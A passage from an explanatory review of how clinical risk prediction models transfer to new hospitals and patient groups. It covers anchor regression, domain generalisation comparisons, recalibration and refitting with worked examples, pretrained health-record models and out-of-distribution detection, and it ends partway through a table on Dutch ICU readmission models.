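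| γ | Weight of dose | Average squared error at A and B | Average squared error at C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 11.4 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 6.0 |
| 16 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| Very large | Near 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Ordinary regression is the best method at the training hospitals and by far the worst at C. The best value of γ for C is 16, because C's average dose is 4 units from the training average of 5, while A's and B's are each 1 unit from it, and 4² is 16. The theory behind anchor regression generalises this result. If its assumptions hold, the method minimises the worst error over all shifts that are in the same directions as those between the training hospitals and have a squared size up to γ times as large.

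Londschien and colleagues extended the method to boosted trees, because linear models may miss complex relations in clinical data. In their extension, anchor boosting, each new tree fits a patient's residual from the earlier trees plus γ − 1 times the average residual at that patient's hospital. For example, if γ is 4 and the hospital's average residual is 0.8, the new tree fits a value of 1 + 3 × 0.8 = 3.4 for a patient with a residual of 1. The algorithm then sets the tree's output values to minimise the penalised error. Without this step, training broke down at values of γ of 50 or more, even with very small updates.

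The theoretical guarantee applies to the linear method. There is no comparable guarantee for anchor boosting.

### Early comparisons with pooled training

The first clinical comparisons, published from 2021 to 2023, gave little reason to replace pooled training. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021) compared pooled training with seven other methods, including GroupDRO, VREx, CORAL and MLDG. The models predicted death in hospital for 30,680 eICU patients, with three American regions used for training and the South for testing. Pooled training had an AUROC of 0.879 in the South, compared with 0.852 for a model trained on southern data, so the other methods had no drop in performance to prevent. Strong penalties made the models worse.

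Zhang and colleagues then deliberately caused a drop in performance by adding a false predictor that matched the outcome for 80% to 100% of patients in the training regions but only 10% in the South. The model from pooled training relied on this predictor, and its score fell to 0.305, far worse than chance. The other methods scored only 0.317 to 0.400.

Changing the validation data used to choose each model's settings helped much more than changing the training method. Choosing settings on a separate group of hospitals, where the false predictor was pure noise, raised pooled training to 0.678 and the best alternative to 0.733. A developer can do this only with data from hospitals that resemble the new one more closely than the training hospitals do.

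In another experiment, they removed patients selectively so that death was much more common among men in the training regions and among women in the South. A model that ignored this artificial link between sex and death should have been both more accurate and fairer, but no method improved both accuracy and fairness. Pooled training had an AUROC of 0.766, and the other methods ranged from 0.750 to 0.782. When the models could use sex as a predictor, the AUROC of pooled training fell to 0.652, and no other method exceeded 0.657.

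In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (2022), Guo, Pfohl and colleagues studied changes over time at the Boston hospital that supplied MIMIC-IV. They treated three-year periods as separate hospitals, training models on patients from 2008 to 2016 and testing them on patients from 2017 to 2019. The models predicted death, sepsis, long stays and the need for a ventilator. GroupDRO, CORAL and three other methods performed about as well as pooled training, with small differences in both directions.

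Newer data made a larger difference. Extending the training data from 2008–2010 to 2008–2016 raised the AUROC by up to 0.049, and models trained on patients from 2017 to 2019 scored up to 0.071 higher still. Guo and colleagues' tuning procedure tended to choose penalties so weak that they hardly affected training, and stronger penalties didn't help.

Rockenschaub and colleagues ran a harder test, because models performed clearly worse when moved between their four databases. They left out each database in turn for three outcomes, which gave 12 tests per method. The table shows each method's average AUROC and its best and worst results relative to pooled training.

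| Method | Average AUROC | Largest gain | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 0.786 | – | – |
| GroupDRO | 0.787 | 0.015 | 0.014 |
| CORAL | 0.779 | 0.030 | 0.081 |
| MLDG | 0.777 | 0.010 | 0.061 |
| VREx | 0.748 | 0.071 | 0.148 |
| Fishr | 0.675 | 0.047 | 0.203 |

GroupDRO did significantly better than pooled training in two tests and significantly worse in none. This is weak evidence in its favour because the significance threshold was lenient (p < 0.1). At that threshold, chance alone would produce about one significant difference in 12 tests.

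The largest gain came from VREx, which raised the AUROC for kidney injury in the Swiss database from 0.683 to 0.754. This closed half of the gap with a model trained on Swiss patients. But VREx lowered the AUROC for kidney injury in each of the other three databases, by 0.054 to 0.148. A hospital with no outcome data of its own could not tell whether VREx would raise or lower its AUROC.

These results also make it less likely that the American databases worsened the Swiss predictions because they were larger. The study's formula for pooled training weights each database equally, and GroupDRO, which adjusts the weights, reached only 0.686.

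The range of settings tried may have put some methods at a disadvantage. Rockenschaub and colleagues tried penalty strengths between 100 and 10,000 for VREx, CORAL and Fishr, so tuning could not bring these methods close to pooled training, which it did in the study by Guo and colleagues. In the example above, a λ of 10 was already enough to make VREx less accurate at two hospitals. Rockenschaub and colleagues also note that three training databases may be too few to show which relations are stable.

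### Newer methods and comparisons

GroupDRO also failed to beat pooling in *ARMD-Predict*, an October 2026 study of antibiotic resistance. Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues (2026) used 7.5 million laboratory results from adults at four American academic centres to predict, before culture results arrived, whether an antibiotic would work. At Mass General Brigham in Boston, the median AUROC across 24 combinations of antibiotic, sample type and care setting was 0.711 with GroupDRO and 0.720 with pooled training. But that centre had supplied some of the training data, and when the researchers trained models without its data, they did not include GroupDRO. Their result therefore shows that GroupDRO didn't help at a hospital whose data was used in training, but helping at such hospitals is not its main purpose.

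*Discovering Hierarchy-Grounded Domains with Adaptive Granularity for Clinical Domain Generalization* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports better results from comparing groups of patients with related diagnoses instead of comparing hospitals. Its method, UdonCare, forms these groups from the standard tree of diagnosis codes, in which heart failure, for example, is a branch with many specific types below it. UdonCare merges types that have similar representations in the model and keeps the others separate. A patient with several diagnoses can belong to several groups.

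UdonCare then tries to remove information about group membership from the model's summary of each patient. If p is the list of numbers that summarises the patient and r is a similar list computed from the patient's groups, the method predicts from

h = p − r × (p · r) / (r · r)

which takes away the part of p that points in the same direction as r. For instance, if p is (3, 4) and r is (1, 0), then h is (0, 4).

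The table gives AUROCs from three tests. In the first, Hu and colleagues trained on patients with public insurance and tested on those with private insurance. In the second, they trained on earlier patients and tested on those admitted after 2017. In the third, they left out the hospitals in the American Midwest. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is an older method that looks for features from which the same final prediction rule works best at every site.

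| Outcome and database | Ordinary training | MLDG | IRM | UdonCare | Trained on the test population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death, MIMIC-III | 0.550 | 0.641 | 0.654 | 0.688 | 0.706 |
| Death, MIMIC-IV | 0.591 | 0.628 | 0.624 | 0.667 | 0.689 |
| Readmission, eICU | 0.513 | 0.543 | 0.583 | 0.621 | 0.693 |

UdonCare performed best each time, but the older methods MLDG and IRM also beat ordinary training by 0.03 to 0.10, although neither had shown a consistent advantage in the earlier studies. One possible reason is that ordinary training did unusually badly here, with an AUROC for readmission of 0.513, barely better than chance.

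Another possible reason is the choice of predictors. Hu and colleagues relied on codes for diagnoses and treatments, while Zhang and colleagues mostly used measurements such as vital signs and laboratory tests. Coding varies between hospitals, as seen with the kidney injury model from Kansas, so these methods may help more when models depend on codes. Comparing both kinds of predictor on the same patients and outcomes would help test this explanation.

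None of the three tests involved a patient group missing from the training data. The split by insurance comes closest, because Medicare mainly covers people aged 65 or over, so privately insured patients tend to be younger. But the training data also included Medicaid patients, who can be adults of any age. The main experiments used only patients with at least two hospital visits.

### Anchor regression on nine databases

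Londschien and colleagues found more consistent gains with anchor methods. When they predicted creatinine 24 hours ahead with boosted trees, the anchor penalty lowered the squared error by about 1% in eICU, the Swiss HiRID, MIMIC-III and a group of hospitals around Chicago, and by about 3% at the children's hospital in Hangzhou. The linear version improved predictions by 1% to 3% for Hangzhou, for adults in Zigong and for the Austrian hospital. For kidney injury, a measure of how well the model finds rare events improved by about 4% for the Hangzhou children and about 1% in some other databases.

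A 1% gain can matter because adding local patients also improves a model slowly. For some databases, including MIMIC-III with boosted trees and eICU with the linear version, matching the outside model took about twice as many local patients with the penalty as without it. The children's hospital had the largest percentage gain, but the gain was small when measured in local patients, since fewer than 100 local children were still enough to match the outside model.

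To get these gains, a hospital would have to choose γ well without seeing its own patients' outcomes. The natural choice is the value that works best on average in leave-one-site-out tests on the training databases. This usually gave a γ between 1 and 4, which was reasonable for databases similar to the training data but too low for the most unusual ones, including the children's hospital. In theory, γ should be larger when the expected shift is larger, but the best value also depended on the model's other settings. In the linear version, making the ordinary penalty on large weights ten times stronger lowered the best γ about tenfold.

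The databases also violated the theory's assumption that outcomes are equally hard to predict everywhere. Differences in difficulty between databases were much larger than the gains from the penalty, so the database with the largest error was not necessarily the one with the largest shift.

### When the training hospitals all lack the same group

Anchor regression protects against larger versions of the differences between the training hospitals. If all of them treat only adults, none of those differences is between adults and children. Suppose weight were a second predictor in the example with hospitals A and B, unrelated to dose, and patients at both hospitals averaged 80 kg. Changing the coefficient for weight would not change the difference between the two hospitals' average residuals, so the penalty would not affect that coefficient, however large γ was. At a children's hospital with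 an average weight of 12 kg, an error of 0.05 points per kilogram in the coefficient would shift the average prediction by 3.4 points.

The other methods have the same problem because they also train only on adult hospitals. GroupDRO tries to reduce error at the training hospital where it is highest. VREx, CORAL and Fishr compare the training hospitals with one another, and MLDG holds some of them out during training to simulate a new hospital.

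Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, analyse linear models when new data shift in a direction not seen at the training sites. Many relations between predictors and outcome then fit the training data equally well but give different predictions for the new population, so the lowest error that any method can guarantee rises as the shift grows. Kostin and colleagues also prove that existing robust methods do not achieve this lowest error, and they propose choosing the model with the smallest worst-case error across all the relations that fit the training data.

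The method requires a bound on the size and direction of the shift, which a hospital could calculate from its patients' predictor values without knowing any outcomes. It has no clinical results yet, but in tests on gene data it did better than existing methods, and its advantage grew as more of the test data came from unseen conditions.

The anchor study's largest percentage gains were for the children's hospital in Hangzhou. This could mean that the penalty corrected for age, but the Hangzhou records also differ from the adult records in other ways, such as how often staff took measurements. Some of these differences also exist between the adult databases, and the penalty could help with those without correcting for age.

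The newborns in MIMIC-III may also have created a difference in body weight between databases that the penalty used. Repeating the experiment without the newborns would show how much of the gain depended on them.

Londschien and colleagues also tried different anchors. When they predicted lactate, the linear method could improve results for the children's hospital with the database, the patients' diagnoses or even each patient's identity as the anchor. Using diagnoses violates the theory's assumptions, because hospitals usually assign diagnosis codes at the end of a stay. Londschien and colleagues conclude that the method may be useful more widely than its theory suggests. That is encouraging for groups missing from the training data, but the theory doesn't fully explain the gains, so we can't use it to tell whether they would extend to another group.

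A developer with only adult data could try age, which was not among the variables tested, as the anchor. The penalty would discourage average errors that change with age among adults. But the guarantee would cover a three-year-old only if the relations found between ages 18 and 90 continued in a straight line into early childhood.

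## Adapting a model with data from the new patients

Once a hospital has recorded outcomes for some of the new patients, it can measure how they differ from the original patients and correct the model. Without those outcomes, a developer can only assume how the groups differ. Corrections range from changing one number in the model to building a new one. The best choice depends mainly on how many local patients have had the event the model predicts.

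### From one new number to a new model

The table lists the main options, roughly in order of how much local data they need.

| Update | What changes | Numbers to estimate | Effect on ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| New intercept | Everyone's odds, by the same factor | 1 | None |
| New intercept and slope | Also how far apart the risks are | 2 | None |
| Re-estimated coefficients | The weight of each predictor | One per predictor | Can improve it |
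| Refitted tree leaves | The values at the ends of the branches, but not the branches | Often thousands | Can improve it |
| Fine-tuning | Some or all of a neural network's weights | Often millions | Can improve it |
| New model | Everything | All of them | Can improve it |

Hospitals usually call the first two options recalibration. A new intercept corrects predicted risks that are consistently too high or too low. A new slope corrects predicted risks that are too extreme or not extreme enough. For example, a slope of 0.5 turns predictions of 10% and 90% into 25% and 75%.

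Even re-estimating only the model's intercept takes a fair amount of data when the outcome is rare. The standard error of the new intercept is then about 1/√d, where d is the number of local patients who had the event. With 10 events, the corrected odds could be wrong by a factor of 1.9 in either direction, and with 100 events by a factor of 1.2. If the event is death and 5% of patients die, it takes 2,000 patients to observe 100 events.

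### Recalibrating a kidney injury model in Wuxi

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, used Boston data from MIMIC-IV to build a boosted-tree model for adults entering intensive care after heart surgery. It uses 20 variables to predict kidney injury within 48 hours of admission. They then tested it on 395 intensive care stays at a hospital in Wuxi, China. Kidney injury occurred in 76.2% of the 5,288 Boston patients but in 28.1% (111) of the Wuxi stays.

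The unadjusted model ranked the Wuxi patients fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.764, compared with 0.659 on held-out Boston patients. But its probabilities were far too high. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), was 0.364. That is worse than 0.202, the score from giving every Wuxi patient the local average risk of 28.1%.

To find the correction, a hospital fits a logistic regression to its own patients, with the old model's log-odds as the only predictor:

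new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

In Wuxi, the intercept a was −2.11 and the slope b was 1.06. A predicted risk of 76% then changes as follows:

1. The old odds are 0.76/0.24 = 3.17, and their logarithm is 1.15.
2. The new log-odds are −2.11 + 1.06 × 1.15 = −0.89.
3. The new odds are e^−0.89 = 0.41, which is a risk of 0.41/1.41, or about 29%.

Recalibration changes a prediction of 50% to 11% and one of 90% to 55%. Because the slope is close to 1, changing only the intercept would give nearly the same results. Yang and colleagues recommend estimating a new intercept before using the model locally, or refitting the whole model if the hospital has enough patients. With 111 events, the range around the corrected 29% is roughly 25% to 34%, which is precise enough for many purposes.

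When recalibration changes a model's predicted probabilities, the alert threshold has to change too. At the Boston threshold of about 76% predicted risk, the model flagged 71% of the Wuxi patients who developed kidney injury and correctly left 74% of the others unflagged. After recalibration, a threshold of 29% would flag the same patients. If a hospital recalibrated the model but kept the 76% threshold, it would flag only patients whose original predicted risk was above about 96%.

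The calculation also doesn't show why the rates differ. The diagnosis depends on how a patient's creatinine compares with their baseline, which hospitals can define in several ways. Yang and colleagues used the lowest value from the week before intensive care. When they instead estimated each Wuxi patient's baseline by assuming a standard level of kidney function, the local rate rose from 28% to 80.5%. By that definition, kidney injury was more common in Wuxi than in Boston, and the predictions would have needed to go up slightly. An earlier study of heart surgery patients in MIMIC-IV, which Yang and colleagues cite, found a rate of about 62%, well below their own 76%. A hospital should therefore check that its outcome definition matches the developers' before it recalibrates, or it may adjust the predictions for a difference in definitions.

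### What recalibration cannot mend

Recalibration with a positive slope doesn't change how a model ranks patients, so the AUROC stays the same. This didn't matter for the kidney injury model, which already ranked patients in Wuxi adequately. But the study's other model, which predicts a reduced level of consciousness in the first 24 hours, had an AUROC of 0.951 in Boston and only 0.679 in Wuxi, and a new intercept or slope could not raise it.

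Sedation may be part of the reason. Doctors sedated 97% of the Boston patients but only 31% of those in Wuxi, so the Boston data gave the model few examples of low consciousness without sedation to learn from. The Boston figure probably also overstated the model's performance, because the predictors came from the same 24 hours as the outcome and one of them was a severity score that includes the level of consciousness.

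A single correction for all patients can also hide errors in one group. Suppose a hospital treats 900 adults with a true risk of 10% and 100 children with a true risk of 20%. An imported model predicts twice the true odds for adults and half the true odds for children, which gives risks of 18% and 11%. It predicts too many events overall, so the hospital fits a new intercept that lowers everyone's odds. The predicted risk for adults falls to 11.5%, which is close to the truth, but the predicted risk for children falls to 7%. The predicted number of events now matches the observed number, even though the predictions for children are worse than before.

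Giving the children their own intercept would solve this and require estimating only one more number. With 20 events among 100 children, the corrected risk for a child would probably fall between 13% and 29%, which is imprecise but much better than 7%. Separate intercepts can also improve how the model ranks children against adults, but not how it ranks children against one another.

### Refitting coefficients and trees

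To improve the ranking within a group, a hospital has to change how the model uses its predictors. If it estimates every coefficient afresh from a few dozen patients, it loses what the original data contributed and mostly fits chance patterns. Londschien and colleagues avoid this by penalising coefficients for moving away from their old values. For a linear model, they minimise

Σᵢ (yᵢ − Xᵢβ)² + α × ‖β − β_old‖²

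where the sum runs over local patients and the second term is the squared distance between the new and old coefficients. A large α keeps the model close to the original, and a small one lets the local data decide. They choose α by cross-validation on the local patients.

Suppose a model has a single predictor, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. The old coefficient is 0.8, and fitting the local data alone gives 0.4. With α at 100, the refitted coefficient is 0.72 with 25 local patients, 0.60 with 100 and 0.44 with 900, so it gets close to the local value only when there are many local patients.

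The study's method for boosted trees works on the same principle. It runs the local patients through each existing tree, calculates the value that fits the patients in each leaf, and takes a weighted average of this and the leaf's old value. For example, if the old value is 0.30 with a weight of 0.6, and the value calculated from the local patients is 0.10, the new value is 0.22. Leaves that no local patient reaches keep their old values. The model in the study had 1,000 trees with up to eight leaves each, so refitting could change as many as 8,000 values, but the averaging stops small samples from changing them much.

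Refitting updates the values in the leaves but keeps the same branches, which could limit how much it helps an absent group. Trees trained on adults might split patients at 60 kg and 90 kg but not at 15 kg. After refitting, a tree's leaf for patients under 60 kg could hold a suitable average for children, but that tree would still give the same value to a toddler and a 12-year-old. Separating them would require new branches, and learning where to put branches takes more data than updating leaf values.

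### When to use, refit or ignore an outside model

Londschien and colleagues' tests with small local samples also show how much local data each choice needs. At each sample size, they compared the unchanged outside model and the purely local model with a third option, the outside model refitted to the sample. They describe three regimes:

- With very few local patients, the unchanged outside model is best, because refitting adds more noise than information.
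- With more, the refitted model is best.
- With very many, a purely local model is best, and the outside data add nothing.

For eICU and four of the other main databases, a model trained only on local patients matched the unchanged outside model once it had 1,500 to 15,000 of them. Combining the two still gave better predictions than either alone at that point. The outside data stopped being useful only at much larger numbers of local patients, between 10,000 and 50,000 depending on the database and the task.

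At the children's hospital in Hangzhou, the outside data were only about as useful as data from 100 local children for predicting creatinine or lactate, so refitting should start to help by the time the hospital has data from that many. PICdb covers 12,881 children over nine years, so a hospital of that size would admit 100 in about a month. A model that predicts death would need longer, because only the few children who die add much information about death, whereas every child with a creatinine measurement adds information about creatinine.

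The eICU figures apply to a pool of 208 hospitals, which contributed an average of fewer than 1,000 stays each over two years. If the same thresholds held for single hospitals, most would have far too little data to ignore outside sources. The thresholds may be lower for a single hospital, because its patients are more alike than patients across all 208, so each local record may be more useful.

### Pretrained record models

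Health-record foundation models offer another way to use local data. Developers pretrain a model on many patients' records without outcome labels, usually by having it predict the next event in each record, such as a diagnosis, drug or test result. The model then condenses any patient's history into a list of several hundred numbers, and a hospital uses its local data to fit a logistic regression that predicts an outcome from that list.

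Local data can be used to fit the final regression or to continue pretraining, in which the network keeps learning to predict the next event, now in local records. Fitting the regression requires patients with known outcomes, but continued pretraining does not, so it could help with a group missing from the original training data that has many records but few recorded outcomes.

Guo, Fries and colleagues (2024) ran an early test across hospitals in *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model*. They took a Stanford model with 141 million weights, pretrained on 2.57 million patients, including those of a children's hospital, and tested it on data from the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto and from MIMIC-IV. The team also tested a model pretrained on MIMIC-IV on the Toronto data. This comes closer to testing an absent group because the MIMIC-IV patients were adults,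 apart from any newborns still in the early version of the database that the team used.

The table shows AUROCs for the Toronto children. The eight tasks were to predict death, long stays, readmission and five abnormal laboratory results. "Continued" marks results after continued pretraining on Toronto records.

| Model | Average of eight tasks | Death in hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees trained in Toronto | 0.855 | 0.893 |
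| Boston model, unchanged | 0.851 | 0.885 |
| Boston model, continued | 0.886 | 0.946 |
| Stanford model, unchanged | 0.880 | 0.941 |
| Stanford model, continued | 0.901 | 0.957 |
| Same kind of model pretrained only in Toronto | 0.899 | 0.968 |

The Boston model was pretrained on adults, but its summaries of children's records were usable even before it was adapted. It performed about as well as ordinary boosted trees trained only on Toronto children. Continued pretraining on local records then closed almost three-quarters of the gap between it and the model pretrained in Toronto.

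This result is less encouraging for hospitals with little data. "Unchanged" refers only to the pretrained network. In every case, the team fitted the final regressions to data from thousands of Toronto children with known outcomes. Toronto also had records from up to 1.6 million patients for pretraining. The Stanford model may have outperformed the Boston one because its training data included a children's hospital or because it was trained on many more patients. The test set contained only about 32 deaths, so the differences in the last column are uncertain.

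Guo and colleagues also tested smaller amounts of local data. The Stanford model needed continued pretraining on 10% of the Toronto pretraining records, or 40% of those in MIMIC-IV, to perform about as well as a model pretrained locally on all the records in the same dataset. With 128 labelled patients per task, half of whom had the outcome, it matched boosted trees trained on all the labelled data.

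That figure of 128 is harder to reach than it sounds when the outcome is rare. Only 0.6% of the Toronto children died, so a hospital would have to wait for more than 11,000 admissions to collect 64 deaths. Very low sodium was rarer still, with 92 cases in almost 38,000 children. The method saves a great deal of labour where someone has to check each outcome by hand, but it does not shorten the wait for rare outcomes.

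### Rapid gains from a small sample

Jang, Yoon and Lee (2025), in *PULSE-ICU*, pretrained a network on 57,726 intensive care stays from MIMIC-IV by hiding some events and measured values and having the network restore them, then trained it to predict 18 outcomes. Its AUROC averaged only about 0.65 when they applied it without any local data to the Swiss dataset HiRID, eICU and another public set of intensive care stays. After fine-tuning on 1% of HiRID's labelled data, about 300 stays, it reached an AUROC of 0.812 to 0.861 there, depending on which parts of the long patient records the team used.

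Comparing those figures exaggerates the gain somewhat, because the 0.65 is an average over all the outside datasets and the higher figures are for HiRID alone. The 0.65 was also an unusually low starting point, since Rockenschaub and colleagues' ordinary networks for predicting ICU death mostly transferred much better. PULSE-ICU had been trained on 951 kinds of event, only 38 of which were available in HiRID, and HiRID had about six times as many entries per stay. Some of the benefit of the 300 stays probably came from the network learning a new record format rather than new facts about patients.

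Fine-tuning on 30% of a site's data beat training the same network from scratch on all of it, except in eICU, which had about 127,500 stays. This fits the three regimes, since data from elsewhere adds little to a dataset that large. The benefit for predicting ICU death also varied by dataset. With all the local data, Jang and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.927 in HiRID, compared with 0.849 for the best earlier model they cite. In eICU, the corresponding figures were 0.864 and 0.860. The earlier figures come from another study, so differences in which patients were included may explain part of the gap in HiRID.

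### When the vocabulary doesn't match

Most pretrained record models have a fixed vocabulary of the events that appeared in their pretraining data. If a new hospital records an event with a code outside that vocabulary, the model drops the event. The same problem made the Kansas kidney injury model miss vancomycin at other hospitals, but it is more serious for a model that uses the whole record.

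In *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied a model pretrained on the Toronto children to MIMIC-IV without changing its weights. Although 69.8% of the events were outside the model's vocabulary, its average AUROC over 13 tasks was 0.815, compared with 0.842 for a model pretrained on MIMIC-IV. The loss was small partly because the final regressions were fitted to Boston patients with known outcomes, and partly because numeric test results, which tend to be informative, matched the vocabulary more often than other events.

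Even a matching code can be misleading when the new patients differ in age from those in the pretraining data. The model records each test result by which tenth of the pretraining range it falls in. Creatinine is lower in children, so a healthy adult's value would often fall in the highest tenths. The model also records the time of each event as the patient's age in days, which improved predictions in Toronto but not in Boston, probably because the pretraining data included no adult ages. The experiment cannot separate these effects from those of the missing codes or other differences between the hospitals.

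*PORTER*, a later model from the same Toronto group, replaces the fixed vocabulary with text descriptions, such as the name of a blood test. A language model that already covers medical terms turns each description into a list of numbers. Descriptions with similar meanings get similar lists, so nobody has to match a new hospital's events by hand. Guo, Vettese and colleagues (2026) compared *PORTER* with a fixed-vocabulary model that was otherwise the same.

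| Test | PORTER | Fixed vocabulary | Trained on the test data's own vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto, same event names | 0.884 | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| Toronto, different event names | 0.848 | Not possible | 0.873 |
| MIMIC-IV | 0.823 | 0.810 | 0.848 |

The second test used the same children and events, but took the event names from the hospital's own system instead of a research standard. Only two of the roughly 20,000 standard descriptions appeared in the hospital's version. This mismatch can occur whenever developers train a model on tidied research data and the hospital then connects it to live records, so a change in vocabulary can reduce accuracy even when the patients are the same.

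In MIMIC-IV, PORTER closed about a third of the gap between the fixed-vocabulary model and the one pretrained there, so missing events were not the only difficulty. As a control, the team gave each description a random list of numbers, so that the model kept every event but had no information about what the unfamiliar ones meant. The AUROC in MIMIC-IV was then 0.812, hardly better than when the unfamiliar events were dropped, which suggests that most of PORTER's advantage came from the meaning of the descriptions.

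PORTER also scales test results in a way that may suit patients of different ages. Where the hospital supplies a normal range, the model uses the result's position relative to that range, with 0 for the lower limit and 1 for the upper. Suppose the normal range for creatinine is 0.2 to 0.5 mg/dL for a young child and 0.6 to 1.2 for an adult. A value of 0.8 becomes 2.0 for the child, which is very high, and 0.33 for the adult, which is normal. This works only if the hospital records age-specific ranges, and it does not correct for differences between age groups in how a high value relates to the outcome.

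Models that use text descriptions can also combine data recorded in different languages. Hur, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-lingual Multi-institutional Electronic Health Record based Predictive Model*, translated the Dutch and German terms in three databases into English and trained one model on these databases and four American ones. Its average AUROC was 0.788, compared with 0.776 for the same kind of model trained on each dataset separately. When they trained a model at one site and fine-tuned it on 10% of another site's data, it performed about as well as a model built on 48 variables that people had matched by hand, so the main benefit was less manual work rather than greater accuracy. All the patients were adults, so the study offers no evidence about children.

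### Small groups and harm to others

A group that was absent from the original training data is often small at the new hospital too. A general hospital that admits 30 children a year to intensive care, two of whom die, would need five years to collect the 10 deaths needed to estimate even a rough intercept. By then, treatment or record-keeping may have changed. The hospital could combine its records with those of similar hospitals, or use a correction estimated at a children's hospital, but either approach depends on the children and their care being similar across the hospitals.

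The hospital also needs data from some of those few deaths to test the updated model. Even with cross-validation, the accuracy estimate would have a very wide margin of error.

Updating a model for one population can make it worse for another. When researchers extended the veterans' kidney injury model with Michigan patients, it became slightly less accurate for veterans. Tan and colleagues' recalibration on mostly white patients improved accuracy for that group but sharply reduced it for patients recorded as "other". Training a neural network on new data can also overwrite what it learned from the old data, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Guo and colleagues mention this risk in their 2024 study, but they tested each adapted model only on the hospital whose records they had added. Jang and colleagues also tested fine-tuned models on the new sites, so neither study measured whether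 the models became less accurate for the original patients.

If the new patients are at a separate hospital, the simplest precaution is to keep using the original model for everyone else. A hospital that treats both groups can use the updated model for the new group and the original for the rest. If it wants a single model for all its patients, it needs to compare the original and updated models in each group before switching.

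## Judging in advance whether a model suits a patient or group

A hospital cannot measure a model's accuracy for a group, or correct the model's errors for that group, until it has recorded enough of the group's outcomes. Before then, it may still be able to identify patients for whom the model is likely to do badly, and warn staff about those predictions or withhold them. Researchers compare individual patients' records with the training data, and whole groups with the cohorts used to build the available models.

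### Scoring how unusual a record is

Out-of-distribution detection scores how far a new patient's record is from the training data. One common method uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a record into a few numbers and then rebuilds the record from them:

1. Train the autoencoder on past patients' records, without their outcomes, so that the rebuilt values are as close as possible to the originals.
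2. Calculate the reconstruction error, the squared difference between original and rebuilt values, for other patients from the same source.
3. Choose a threshold. The 90th percentile of these errors, for example, would flag about a tenth of familiar patients.
4. Calculate the error for each new patient, and flag those above the threshold.

Suppose a record contains two blood pressure measurements that normally rise and fall together, each scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An autoencoder that can keep only one number will store roughly their average and use it to rebuild both. It would rebuild one patient's values of 2 and 2 exactly, for an error of 0, but rebuild another's values of 1 and −1 as 0 and 0, for an error of 2. The second patient's error is higher because the combination is rare, but checking each predictor's range separately would miss this because each value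 is closer to average than the first patient's.

A developer can give hospitals a trained autoencoder without giving them the original patients' records, whereas the membership model described earlier needs records from both populations.

### Tests on clinical records

In the doctoral thesis *Out-of-distribution detection for reliable medical AI*, Azizmalayeri (2026) concludes that current methods can detect obvious outliers but struggle with subtler differences. Much of the evidence comes from *Unmasking the Chameleons*, in which Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023) compared 24 methods on adults in eICU and MIMIC-IV. They trained each method on one set of patients, then used it to score patients who were similar to that set and patients who were different. The table gives the AUROC for telling these two groups apart.

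| Familiar patients | Different patients | Autoencoder | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| eICU | MIMIC-IV | 0.965 | 1.000 |
| MIMIC-IV | eICU | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Heart and vascular unit, MIMIC-IV | Other units | 0.794 | 0.797 |
| White patients, eICU | Other ethnic groups | 0.551 | 0.611 |
| Women, eICU | Men | 0.510 | 0.551 |
| Over 70, eICU | 70 or under | 0.500 | 0.517 |

The best detectors separated the two databases almost perfectly, but they may have picked up differences in hospital practice rather than in patients, because the inputs included the number of times staff took each measurement. They did little better than chance at separating patients by sex or age. This isn't necessarily a fault, since men's and women's vital signs overlap heavily and a model may predict equally well for both. But if a detector doesn't flag a patient, that is only weak evidence that the model's training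 data included similar patients. When a hospital knows that a model's developers excluded everyone under 18, checking a patient's recorded age is far more reliable than using a detector.

The model's own confidence is an even worse guide. Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained an ordinary neural network on MIMIC-IV and treated low confidence as the sign of an unfamiliar patient. This method detected eICU patients with an AUROC of 0.134, because the network was usually more confident about them than about familiar patients. The researchers also multiplied one value in each eICU record by 1,000, an exaggerated version of a unit error. The autoencoder detected these records with an AUROC of 0.900, compared with 0.142 for the network's confidence.

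A detector is useful only if the model does worse for the patients the detector flags. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 10,693 patients at five Dutch hospitals who received a new aortic valve through a catheter. A logistic regression was trained on four hospitals to predict death within 30 days and tested at the fifth, and this was repeated until each hospital had been the test site. The Brier score was clearly worse among flagged patients at all five. At one hospital, it worsened slowly as records became more unusual, then sharply in the most unusual tenth.

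Unusual patients may well have higher risks, which could explain part of this difference even if the model predicted each risk correctly. A perfect model has an expected Brier score of 0.029 if every patient in a group has a true risk of 3%, and a worse score of 0.090 if every patient has a true risk of 10%.

### Two ways a detector can mislead

A detector can flag a patient for whom the model works well. Because it doesn't use outcomes, it can also pass an ordinary-looking record from a group in which the same values carry a different risk. *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* (Dam, de Bruin and colleagues, 2025) provides examples close to both errors. The study used records of 44,837 patients from three Dutch hospitals to predict death or a return to intensive care within seven days of leaving it. One hospital, Maasstad, does no heart surgery, so its data included no heart surgery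 patients. At another, OLVG, they made up about 60% of patients.

The table shows how models from these two hospitals performed on heart surgery patients elsewhere. The local AUROC comes from a model trained at the test hospital.

| Trained at | Tested at | AUROC | Local AUROC | Average predicted risk | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maasstad | OLVG | 0.641 | 0.716 | 5.2% | 4.3% |
| Maasstad | Amsterdam UMC | 0.709 | 0.773 | 6.0% | 2.2% |
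| OLVG | Amsterdam UMC | 0.756 | 0.773 | 8.5% | 2.2% |

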